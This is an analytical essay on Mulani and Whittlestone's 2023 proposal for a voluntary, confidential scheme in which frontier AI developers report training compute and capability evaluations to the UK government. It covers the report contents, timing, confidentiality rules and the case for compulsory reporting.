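# Mulani and Whittlestone's 2023 Proposal for Sharing Foundation Model Information with the UK Government

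## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* is a June 2023 blog post by Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone, two AI policy researchers. They ask the UK government to run a voluntary pilot in which the leading AI developers would tell officials, in confidence, what their largest new models can do and how much computing power their training takes. Reporting would start before training and continue after release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted to close what they call the "foresight gap", meaning that the government cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming and so cannot easily prepare for the opportunities or the risks.

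The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the post on its research blog on 16 June 2023. GovAI is a non-profit that spun out of Oxford University in 2021, and posts on the blog represent their authors' views rather than its own. Mulani had been a Winter Fellow there. The fellowships last three months and are for early-stage researchers and people new to the field, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*. Before that, Mulani built machine learning software as a product manager and advised companies and governments on technology.

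Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks. A TIME profile in September 2023 reported that she spent much of her time advising UK officials on the technical details behind AI policy, so the idea had a more direct route to government than most blog posts do. CLTR also recommended the same pilot directly to ministers in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

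### The terms

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI model trained broadly enough that people can apply or adapt it to many tasks. Mulani and Whittlestone address their proposal to frontier developers ("frontier AI labs" in their words), the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in hours of chip use. Language models have tended to improve predictably as developers use more of it, a pattern known as scaling laws. Someone who knows how much compute a company has set aside for its next model can therefore roughly predict how capable that model will be.

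A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether that is work a developer hopes to sell or something dangerous, such as helping with cyberattacks. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that in 2023 testers looked for dangerous abilities mainly by prompting a model repeatedly in different ways. They found only the abilities that their prompts happened to bring out, so a report based on these tests could miss others.

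### The early access pledge

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened the London Tech Week conference on Monday 12 June, four days before the post appeared. In his speech, he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). The access was meant to help build better evaluations and help officials understand what good and harm the systems could do.

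"Priority" access might mean only that the government would get access before others. Sunak gave no date, named no model, and mentioned no information that would come with the access. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

Mulani and Whittlestone took the pledge as a sign that the government had recognised the problem, but they doubted that the pledge would solve it. Nobody had yet set out a procedure for carrying it out, and they thought early access might not, on its own, let the government look ahead thoroughly or far enough. Their caution seems right, because officials can only try out a model once it exists, and by then the developer has made most of the decisions that an early warning would be about.

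### The argument

Mulani and Whittlestone start from the claim that foundation models gain capabilities faster than a government can design and carry out policy. They write that the natural result is "a hasty and panicked approach to policymaking". Their example is the scramble after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which they support with a footnote pointing to the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials.

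ChatGPT is a slightly awkward example because much of the surprise was how many people used it. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a longer briefing that Mulani and Whittlestone both helped to write two months later, cites an analyst's note on ChatGPT's record-breaking growth in users. Officials would have learned little about that growth from advance notice of the model's test scores and compute. Advance notice can still give departments time to prepare, though. An education department that learns in spring what a model will be able to do in autumn has the summer to think about coursework, rather than no time at all if it learns at the launch.

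Mulani and Whittlestone call the degree of risk from the models of 2023 contentious, and their argument does not depend on it. They claim that continued progress could produce models that pose considerable risks in politics, cybersecurity, biotechnology and critical infrastructure, and that some experts expect dangerous capabilities to emerge rapidly. They also want officials to anticipate benefits, for instance in healthcare and education.

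For some years the government could more or less rely on what the companies published, because developers used to disclose the compute and design of a large new model when they released it. But in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

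Outsiders could only make poor guesses about GPT-4's size. In the month the model was released, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used published scaling curves to make two estimates under different assumptions. The first was about 17 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The second was about 1.1 trillion, assuming a design that uses only part of the network at a time. An official with the same public documents could hardly have narrowed this fifteenfold range.

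Mulani and Whittlestone named only GPT-4 as an example of the new secrecy, so their claim of a trend relied on one company. They expected secrecy to increase as capabilities advanced. They accepted the loss of public information and looked for another way to inform the government, without recommending that developers publish more or less.

Developers had begun to adopt new checks to manage risks before release. Those checks take time, so more careful companies may take longer to announce a capability after building it, leaving the public and the government unaware of it in the meantime. For example, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's alignment, the further training that made it respond more safely.

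The same survey describes "predictable scaling", a technique that let OpenAI forecast the finished model's performance from runs that used a small share of the compute. Mulani and Whittlestone do not mention this, but it helps their case a good deal, because it means that well before the launch OpenAI had information about GPT-4's likely performance that the government lacked.

Finally, Mulani and Whittlestone write that leaders of AI labs had said they were willing to share sensitive details with policymakers, and that the government should accept. They again support this in a footnote, with one quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted government to immediately have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". That is encouraging, but it is one executive's general wish, not an offer to hand over training plans. OpenAI had been more specific in one respect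 in its report on GPT-4, where it said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against openness.

In September 2026, Altman confirmed to Axios that the US administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under a voluntary scheme (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He argued that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would matter more as models improve.

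Other groups identified much the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in *Regulating AI in the UK* that the government and regulators had limited information about foundation models. The concern persists in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, which warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

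### UK policy in the middle of 2023

DSIT and the Office for Artificial Intelligence had published the government's main statement on AI, the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, only three months earlier, in March 2023. (A white paper sets out what a government intends to do, and often invites comment.) Ministers proposed principles for existing regulators to apply, each in its own field, and wanted above all to avoid stifling investment.

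Foundation models fitted this scheme badly, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single regulator's field. The white paper's drafters saw some of this difficulty. They wanted foundation models to be a main focus of the government's monitoring, and suggested tracking the compute behind large language models because compute is much easier to assess than data or talent. Mulani and Whittlestone quote the next sentence, which raised the possibility of "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Those requirements would be legally binding, while the post proposed a voluntary pilot.

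Mulani and Whittlestone had the Office for Artificial Intelligence in mind as the recipient of the reports. The Office was used to bringing in outside expertise. ART-AI's *Cat Gray seconded as a policy advisor* describes how a doctoral researcher joined it on secondment and helped design an invitation-only technical workshop for the white paper's consultation.

However, power was already moving to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced on 24 April with £100 million. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) reported that the Taskforce's first job was to build British models that could rival ChatGPT and give the country "sovereign" capabilities. The government's advisory AI Council had been pressing for national capability of this kind since December 2022. By 12 June Sunak was presenting the £100 million as money for safety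 research. On 18 June, two days after the post appeared, the government named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected in *What's the rush* that funding and practical power were bypassing the regulators on whom the white paper relied, who were already short of resources. CLTR, in its evidence to DSIT, warned that parts of the white paper risked going out of date quickly. Government policy was thus still changing when Mulani and Whittlestone made their proposal, and they allowed for this by offering the Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, as an alternative home for the scheme.

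### Where the idea came from

Whittlestone had made an earlier version of the argument with Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure AI. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

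They wanted governments to measure the behaviour and effects of AI systems already in use, and the progress of research. For systems in use, their model was the testing of facial recognition. The Gender Shades project had found in 2018 that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and a US standards agency later tested more than a hundred such systems. To follow research, governments could count papers by field, track scores on standard tests such as *ImageNet*, for image recognition, and estimate from published papers how much compute each result had taken. Since the compute behind a language model is related to its potential for benefit and harm, tracking the heaviest users of compute could give early warning of who was about to deploy a powerful system.

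Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen, deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. The 2023 post reads as though these predictions had come true.

The main difference between the two texts is where governments would get their information. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark said explicitly that they were not seeking privileged access to company secrets, and that governments would look at what an ordinary customer could see. The one exception, mentioned almost in passing, was that monitoring for national security might involve industry and government privately sharing confidential information about emerging threats. Mulani and Whittlestone based their whole design on that exception, because estimating compute from published papers stops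 working when the most important paper of the year leaves the compute out.

The later proposal is also much narrower. It leaves out the audits for bias, the tracking of jobs and the monitoring of harm from systems in use, and covers only a small number of very large or very general models. The post contains no plan for reporting AI incidents, though some summaries credit it with one. In their August briefing, Janjeva and colleagues list incident sharing as a separate policy and cite the June post only for information-sharing between developers and government.

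Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measurement body could easily fail by not quite connecting to the parts of government that make decisions, and they advised starting with small pilots tied to a clear policy need. Their warning applies to both versions. Knowing earlier helps only if somebody then acts earlier, and that is probably the most doubtful assumption in the foresight argument.

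### The interviews

Mulani and Whittlestone held three rounds of interviews for the 2023 proposal. They first spoke to AI policy researchers, including some at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They then spoke to UK officials from bodies including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Government Office for Science, the Foreign Office, the competition regulator and the culture department. Finally, they interviewed staff at frontier developers.

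These are the right people to ask, but Mulani and Whittlestone do not report how many they interviewed, what they asked or what anyone answered. The third round matters most because a voluntary scheme depends on companies agreeing to take part. Readers cannot tell whether the developers' staff liked the plan, merely tolerated it, or asked for changes and got them.

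## How would the information-sharing regime have worked?

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports only on new foundation models that "surpass some level of compute usage or general-purpose capability", but did not specify the level. A model could have qualified on general-purpose capability even if its training used little compute. General-purpose capability has no standard measure, so whether a model qualified would probably have depended on compute in most cases.

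Mulani and Whittlestone chose a single recipient, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, partly to limit paperwork. They thought the scheme might later cover more foreign developers and more kinds of information, and involve working with bodies abroad such as the US standards agency NIST.

### The training run report

Developers would have sent their information in training run reports. Each report would have been a confidential account of one model, started before the model existed and expanded as work progressed. Mulani and Whittlestone compare it to a model card, a summary of a model's properties that a developer issues after release.

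Half of the report would cover capability evaluations:

- the model's intended uses, with benchmark scores for the tasks the developer expects it to perform
- all the evaluations run before training and before deployment, with their results, including tests for harmful tendencies (such as bias or deceptiveness) and for dangerous abilities (such as cyberattacks, weapon design and self-proliferation, which means a model spreading copies of itself)
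- the size and scope of the testing, including who took part and what safeguards they used

An official could tell from a model's intended uses which department to warn, such as the Department for Education for a tutoring model. The benchmark scores would show how well the model does that work.

A company that listed all its evaluations, as the proposal requests, could not send only the flattering results. If the list included no test of weapon design, officials would also know that nobody had checked for that ability. Details of the testing would help them decide how far to trust a reassuring result, since two employees trying prompts for a week will miss things that a team of outside specialists might find. Safeguards during testing matter because testing a model's skill at cyberattacks can be risky if the test machines have internet access.

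Mulani and Whittlestone ask for evaluations from the "pre-training" stage, which is puzzling because there is no model to evaluate then. A developer could send forecasts based on smaller models, like those OpenAI made for GPT-4, or a list of the tests it planned to run. They do not say which they meant, and in practice the first report would have been mostly about compute.

The compute half would contain:

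- the amount of compute in FLOP, and the training time, for example in GPU hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that developers mostly use for training)
- the number and type of chips, and a description of the network that joins them
- the physical location of the chips and the company that provides them

Total FLOP is the most useful figure for forecasting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains how governments can combine scaling laws with trends in compute to predict which developers will matter and what their models might do in the coming years. It also warns that compute is a poor guide to some narrow abilities. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

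Officials could also compare compute with test results. If two models do equally well and the newer one needed half the compute, training methods have improved, and companies with smaller budgets will reach the same abilities sooner than officials had assumed.

The chips and their network indicate how large a model the company could train next. Thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections make a cluster less useful than its chip count suggests. The location shows which country's laws and electricity grid are involved. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted compute data partly to estimate climate impact, and they suggested in a footnote that developers might report energy use directly. Officials can learn from the provider's name which other company holds records of the run.

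Mulani and Whittlestone note that developers already have nearly all of this information, since they run benchmarks anyway and have to budget for compute before they train. Their proposal covers less than some later ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds the model's architecture, how the developer collected and filtered the training data, the training objectives, and the measures taken to reduce risk. Without these, an official would know a model's size and test results, but not much about why it performed as it did. However, OpenAI had just refused to publish its architecture and training methods, among other things, so a shorter list probably made it easier for companies to agree.

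### When the reports would arrive

Developers would send a report before training, update it periodically during training, and send fuller versions before and after deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted officials to have, "if possible", at least a month's notice before training and another month before deployment.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer plans a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters and trains it on 2 trillion (2 × 10¹²) tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a common rule for the compute this takes. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, and about four more on the way back, when the training process works out how to adjust the parameters. That makes six:

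6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer has 4,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. In its data sheet for the chip, NVIDIA (2021) lists a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, each chip manages about 125 trillion operations per second, and the run takes about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 28 days. (At 30 per cent it would take 37 days, and at 50 per cent 22.)

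Let training start on 1 September and finish on 28 September. The developer then spends six months on further training and safety tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and releases the model on 1 April. The reports might look like this:

| Date | Report | What officials would know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Before training | Planned compute of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips, the site and provider, the expected length of the run, and the intended uses |
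| 15 September | During training | Whether the run is on schedule, with about half the compute used, and any early test results |
| 1 March | Before deployment | Final compute and chip-hours, all the evaluations and their results, and who did the testing |
| 1 May | After deployment | Any later test results, and corrections to earlier reports |

In August, eight months before the public saw anything, officials could already compare the new model with the developer's last big model, from a year earlier. If the earlier model took 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, the new one would be on the trend of 4.4-fold growth per year. If it took 10²³, the company would be increasing its training compute twelvefold, and the government should probably expect a bigger surprise than usual.

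They could also estimate the run's energy use. Each chip draws at most 400 watts, and with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the servers and for cooling, the run would use up to about 2.1 gigawatt-hours.

The developer would have to report only the total compute used in training, not the number of parameters or tokens. A model half the size of another but trained on twice as much text would use the same compute, so officials could not tell the two apart, even though the smaller one would be cheaper to run and so might spread faster.

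The timetable also leaves a gap. From the end of September to the start of March, the trained model exists and the developer is finding out what it can do, but no report is due unless "training" includes the later rounds of adjustment. The developer could therefore wait until March to report an alarming test result from November. Requiring a report at the end of the main training run would have fixed this with little extra work.

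### Why early access could not replace the reports

By March, the developer might also let officials use the finished model, as three companies had promised Sunak. Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed this as a complement to the reports, since officials might notice things that were not in them. They gave three reasons why it was not a substitute: the reports would probably include results from tests the government lacked the capacity or expertise to run, officials could not learn some of the reports' contents just by using a model, and some reports would arrive before the model was fully trained.

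The argument about expertise would weaken if the government hired a strong testing team. The rest seems sound, because even excellent testers cannot work out from a chatbot's answers how many chips trained it.

### Who would have read the reports

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts. It would deal with the developers' staff, analyse the reports and pass recommendations to the rest of government. The experts could come on secondment (on loan from another employer) or through the government's existing links with research groups such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. GovAI was willing to help with secondments.

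Three people could probably have kept up with reports on a few models a year, but two experts would likely have struggled to judge results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and chip networks. They would have needed to borrow specialists from elsewhere in government, which would have meant showing the reports to more people.

If neither the Office for Artificial Intelligence nor the Foundation Model Taskforce hosted the team, it could be a more independent body like the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, which was part of the National Cyber Security Centre. According to the trade association techUK, that partnership ran from 2013 to 2023 and grew to more than 17,000 members, who used it to share information about threats. It is a loose model for a scheme in which a few rival companies each report to the state, and its history is slightly discouraging. In techUK's account, the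 Centre took a while to decide where in the agency the partnership belonged, put it under engagement rather than incident management, and eventually closed it after people had moved to other tools.

The team's recommendations would have had three audiences. Bodies that work on technical standards, including the AI Standards Hub, the CDEI and the British Standards Institution, could have used them to set benchmarks, such as the level of compute or capability at which a model falls into a legal category. The pilot had no such threshold, but it might have helped to define one. Regulators, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, could have used the recommendations to write guidance on transparency and good practice. The National Security Council and the government's scientific advisers could have used them to plan for AI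 misuse and AI safety failures.

Academic and other outside organisations, such as the Alan Turing Institute, would also be able to comment on the recommendations, so that the final advice would reflect a range of views. Mulani and Whittlestone do not explain how these organisations could assess the recommendations without being allowed to see the evidence behind them.

### Keeping the reports confidential

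A leaked report could help a competitor or show a criminal how to exploit a model. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted technical controls that would let only a few trusted members of the team open the unredacted reports. Officials and developers would also agree on a protocol for passing information on, which might resemble the Traffic Light Protocol used in cybersecurity.

Under that protocol, whoever supplies a piece of information attaches a label that says how far it may travel. The current labels are in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association:

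- RED information is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER information may go to people who need to know it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. With AMBER+STRICT, it stays inside the organisation.
- GREEN information may circulate in the recipient's wider community, but not publicly.
- CLEAR information may go to anyone.

A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the source. In the example above, the developer might mark its chip count RED and its list of intended uses AMBER. The team could discuss the intended uses with colleagues who needed to know, but would have to ask before giving the chip count to the National Security Council's staff. The team exists to inform other parts of government, so a developer that marked everything RED could make it nearly useless. The team and the developers would also have to agree whether "organisation" meant the Office,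 its department or the entire government.

The labels have no legal force. Tom Millar of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, considers this a strength because people can use them across organisations and national borders (*On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*). The US government follows the labels for information that companies share voluntarily, except where they conflict with law or policy, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). FIRST says the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a RED label would not by itself protect a report from a public request.

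Mulani and Whittlestone thought software might eventually enforce these rules through "structured transparency", meaning ways of letting people use information for an agreed purpose while preventing other uses. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes it as deciding who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge.

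Sharing training run reports presents several obstacles. Anyone who receives a document can copy it. Facts are often bundled together, so a developer proving that its model is below some size may have to reveal the exact size. The recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered the information before sharing it, and any overseer could misuse what it learns. With the right cryptography, a data portal could confirm to an official that a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without disclosing the exact amount of compute.

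Structured transparency was a long way off for a three-person pilot. Bluemke and colleagues say that some of the techniques it relies on still lacked general-purpose software, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which set out the idea, cautions that the techniques are not complete solutions on their own.

Mulani and Whittlestone believed that a small unit with strong security was unlikely to leak. This is plausible for careless leaks, but less so for espionage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a regulator's collection of such reports would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and foreign spies, and that even staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could do substantial harm. The risk from staff movement would be inherent in a team of secondees, who return to their old jobs.

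### What the design leaves out

The lack of a numerical threshold is excusable in a pilot with three or four companies, which could have agreed on one with officials in a meeting, but a larger scheme needs a number. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and that its developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that level. The model in the example would use an eighth of that compute.

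Officials would also have needed rules for counting compute. Mulani and Whittlestone ask for "the amount of compute used", which two honest companies could have calculated quite differently. The European Commission's guidelines (2025), for example, include compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer throws away, but exclude compute used for safety testing. They accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent.

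The proposal does not require incident reporting either. If the model in the example helped someone carry out a cyberattack in June, the developer would not have to disclose it, although it might choose to in a later report. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, including theft of the model itself.

A more serious omission is that the proposal includes no way to check the reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 proposal among others when warning that companies' own reports may be unreliable because of growing incentives to obscure results. Officials could do one simple test by calculating the chip utilisation that the reported figures imply. In the example, 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.7 million chip-hours implies 40 per cent utilisation, which is normal, while 90 per cent or 5 per cent would mean something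 was wrong. But a company that wanted to mislead officials could easily make its figures agree.

Heim and colleagues suggest asking the cloud companies that rent out the chips. They can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, because they need usage data for billing. Without looking at a customer's code or data, they cannot currently tell whether it ran a particular evaluation. An outside check would therefore work much better for the part of the report about compute than for the part about dangerous abilities. It would also be weaker where the developer and the cloud company are closely linked, as with Google DeepMind and Google.

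Finally, the team could only give advice. If the report of 1 August had alarmed the team, it could have warned ministers and asked the developer to wait, but the developer could have refused and started training on 1 September as planned. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

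## Why report privately, and why voluntarily?

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that developers report to government officials rather than to the public, and that they do so by agreement rather than because the law requires it. The two choices are independent, since a law can require confidential reports and companies can choose to publish information, as they did with compute figures before GPT-4.

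### Officials or the public

Some information in a training run report is commercially valuable. A rival that knew a developer's planned compute could estimate how good the next model would be and what it would cost. Other parts are information hazards, meaning true information that is dangerous to spread. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, lists what developers might report about biological risk, including whether a model can tell a user which agents are most hazardous and easiest to obtain. Publishing that a model can do this would show malicious users which model to try.

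In June 2023, private reporting also looked like a way to inform officials without taking anything away from the public, because OpenAI had already stopped publishing the details. That seems right for the pilot itself, but a company could use private reporting to government as an excuse to publish even less.

The main drawback of private reporting is that outsiders cannot check the reports or the government's response to them. If a developer reported that its model showed no skill at weapon design and officials decided to do nothing, researchers could not tell whether the test was sound, and Parliament could not tell whether the officials were right. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in July 2023 that the government already relied largely on industry for its understanding of AI, and that this risked fitting regulation to the needs of incumbent companies. Confidential reports to a team of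 three would do little to fix that. Governments also leak, so the secrets might get out anyway.

Kolt and colleagues would share the results of safety tests with independent experts from universities and civil society, provided they could keep them secure. These experts would also advise officials on what to ask for. Under the 2023 proposal, outside bodies could comment only on the team's recommendations. Showing the evidence to a few experts would make the checking much better, but it would also mean a few more people who might leak it.

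### What developers could publish

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers who should see each of eight kinds of information that a developer has before training starts. He begins from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Under these commitments, a company needs a reason to withhold information from the public.

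The eight items are the training dates, the expected compute, the training data, the expected capabilities, the plan for monitoring the model during training, the computing cluster, the security measures, and the people who will test the model. Several, including compute, the cluster and the testers, are also in Mulani and Whittlestone's training run report.

Officials want to know expected compute, for example, because it shows whether a run will cross a legal threshold, and because they can compare it with the dates, dataset size and predicted capabilities. Scaling laws imply that these should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch gives officials a reason to ask questions. Belfield sees substantial benefits in publishing the figure too, since anyone could then make the same comparison and estimate the run's energy use and emissions. But competitors would also learn about the model's likely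 performance and the company's costs. He concludes only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, and he reaches the same conclusion for four of the other items.

In the previous section's example, a rival that knew the planned 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guessed the type of chip could work out the 2.7 million chip-hours and, at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a cost of about $5.4 million. This information would be most useful to the rival months before release, when it could still change its own plans, and much less useful afterwards. A sensible compromise would be to give officials the compute figure before training and publish it at release. Outside researchers would still get the data, though later, and developers had accepted publication at release until GPT-4.

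Information about security needs to be split differently between the public and the government. Governments want to know whether a developer can protect its training process and its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from sabotage and theft, and whether it needs help. Publishing the details would show attackers where the weak points are. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government much more, including its level on a five-step scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Readers would have to take the company's word for the public statement, so it is worth fairly little, but the case for confidentiality here is strong. Mulani and Whittlestone did not ask for this information, which is odd, since officials who learn that a model is dangerous will presumably want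 to know how easily someone could steal it.

Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to object to publishing the testers' names and how much time they will have, because companies publish this information after training anyway. Publishing it beforehand would let anyone compare what companies promised with what happened. He also expects the locations of the largest clusters to become harder to keep secret as the clusters grow too big to hide from satellites. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, companies would have given officials both the testing details and the locations in confidence. This was probably more confidentiality than necessary, though it might have reassured a company deciding whether to join a pilot.

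### Voluntary or compulsory

Mulani and Whittlestone defend the voluntary design in a single footnote. They write that mandatory or redundant information-sharing may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. Voluntary reports to a single body would help keep the burden on companies light, and if the scheme grew, officials should avoid sending companies the same request from several offices.

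Mulani and Whittlestone do not explain how compulsion would lower the quality of the information companies share, but it plausibly could. A company that is legally required to report may have its lawyers answer only the question in the statute, whereas a volunteer might also mention that its engineers are worried about an odd result in the cyber tests.

The argument about burden is weaker. Duplicate requests are a nuisance even when they are voluntary, and companies could report to a single recipient under a law as easily as under a pilot. Belfield expects the burden to be small anyway, because the paperwork would cost a small fraction of what the training run costs. A better argument, which Mulani and Whittlestone do not make, is that officials and a handful of companies can start a pilot without waiting for Parliament.

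### The disincentive problem

Mulani and Whittlestone raise the objection that their own plan may discourage developers from running important tests. Suppose a developer is considering testing whether its model can help design weapons. A clean result would add a reassuring line to its report, but with an alarming one, officials would know, ministers may press for a delay, and the result may be used in court after an accident. The developer can avoid all of this by skipping the test. Officials would see that the test was missing from the developer's list, but that would embarrass the developer less than an alarming result.

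They suggest giving developers specific assurances about how officials may use the information. More tentatively, they suggest protection from liability.

Assurances to companies can be too broad. If officials promised never to act on a report against the company that sent it, they could not do so even when the report revealed something dangerous. A narrower promise, such as not using reports as grounds for fines, would still let them warn ministers.

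Liability protection, one of Mulani and Whittlestone's two remedies, is harder to fit into a voluntary scheme. A department can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop an injured member of the public from suing and asking a court for the documents. Protection against that would almost certainly need legislation, which their pilot was meant to do without. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability arising from its reports, but as part of regulation rather than their voluntary scheme.

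A legal duty to disclose test results may deter rigorous testing too, as Kolt and colleagues warn. But a legislature can also require the tests, so that developers cannot avoid bad results by not testing.

### The case for compulsion

In a voluntary scheme, a company can omit or misstate results without penalty. If its rivals withhold information, it also has a reason to do so, because otherwise it alone would risk embarrassment or a leak. The developers with the most to hide are the most likely not to take part.

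Voluntary promises have a patchy record. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, reviewed four voluntary frameworks, including the commitments the White House secured in July 2023, and found that none required companies to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card, which describes the safety testing, until August.

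In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, checked whether AI companies had promised to notify governments about dangerous models. Anthropic had said it would tell the US government if a model needed more protection than the company's second level provides. Google DeepMind had said only that it aimed to share information about serious risks it had not yet reduced. The Institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Google DeepMind's mentions the UK.

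Some evidence does fit Mulani and Whittlestone's view that willing companies share more, at least for companies that had safety policies. Pistillo and Stix judged that the leading companies' policies promised considerably more detail about capabilities than the law then required.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to set aside parliamentary time immediately for a law on foundation models that would make reporting by developers mandatory. Its list of what developers should report was longer than the 2023 post's and included access to training data, internal audit results and supply chain information. The requirement would apply to all powerful foundation models available in the UK, because "frontier" is hard to define and keeps changing.

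But the two plans would have begun in much the same way. The Institute accepted that reporting could start voluntarily or by contract, building on the early access pledge, and suggested that companies notify the government when they began large training runs. Mulani and Whittlestone hoped their pilot would eventually inform a wider policy regime, whereas the Institute said from the start that the duties would have to become compulsory. I think the Institute's approach was better, because companies would have known that staying out of the pilot only postponed the duty.

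### Tools for making reports work

Mulani gave comments on a paper by Kolt and colleagues, who include researchers from GovAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposes different tools for voluntary and compulsory schemes. A voluntary scheme would use differential disclosure, which means sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn about a model's architecture, data and compute, but both governments and other developers would receive safety findings. Developers could also send some information, such as evidence of a dangerous capability, only to certain government agencies.

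Reciprocity would give companies a reason to join, because a developer would receive others' safety findings only if it contributed its own. The 2023 proposal offered companies a working relationship with officials, but nothing this concrete. Reciprocity would probably appeal least to the company furthest ahead, since it would share more than it learned.

Companies could protect their reputations by anonymising the reports they send each other, while officials would normally see the names. But there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the source, and Kolt and colleagues admit that the choice of evaluations might reveal it. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Someone would have to judge good faith, and a company that never joined would have no deposit to lose.

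None of this deals very well with a company that lies. Kolt and colleagues propose addressing that through regulation, with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and approved auditors to help detect it. Regulation could also provide the liability safe harbours and fund officials to analyse what they receive.

### Compulsory reporting abroad

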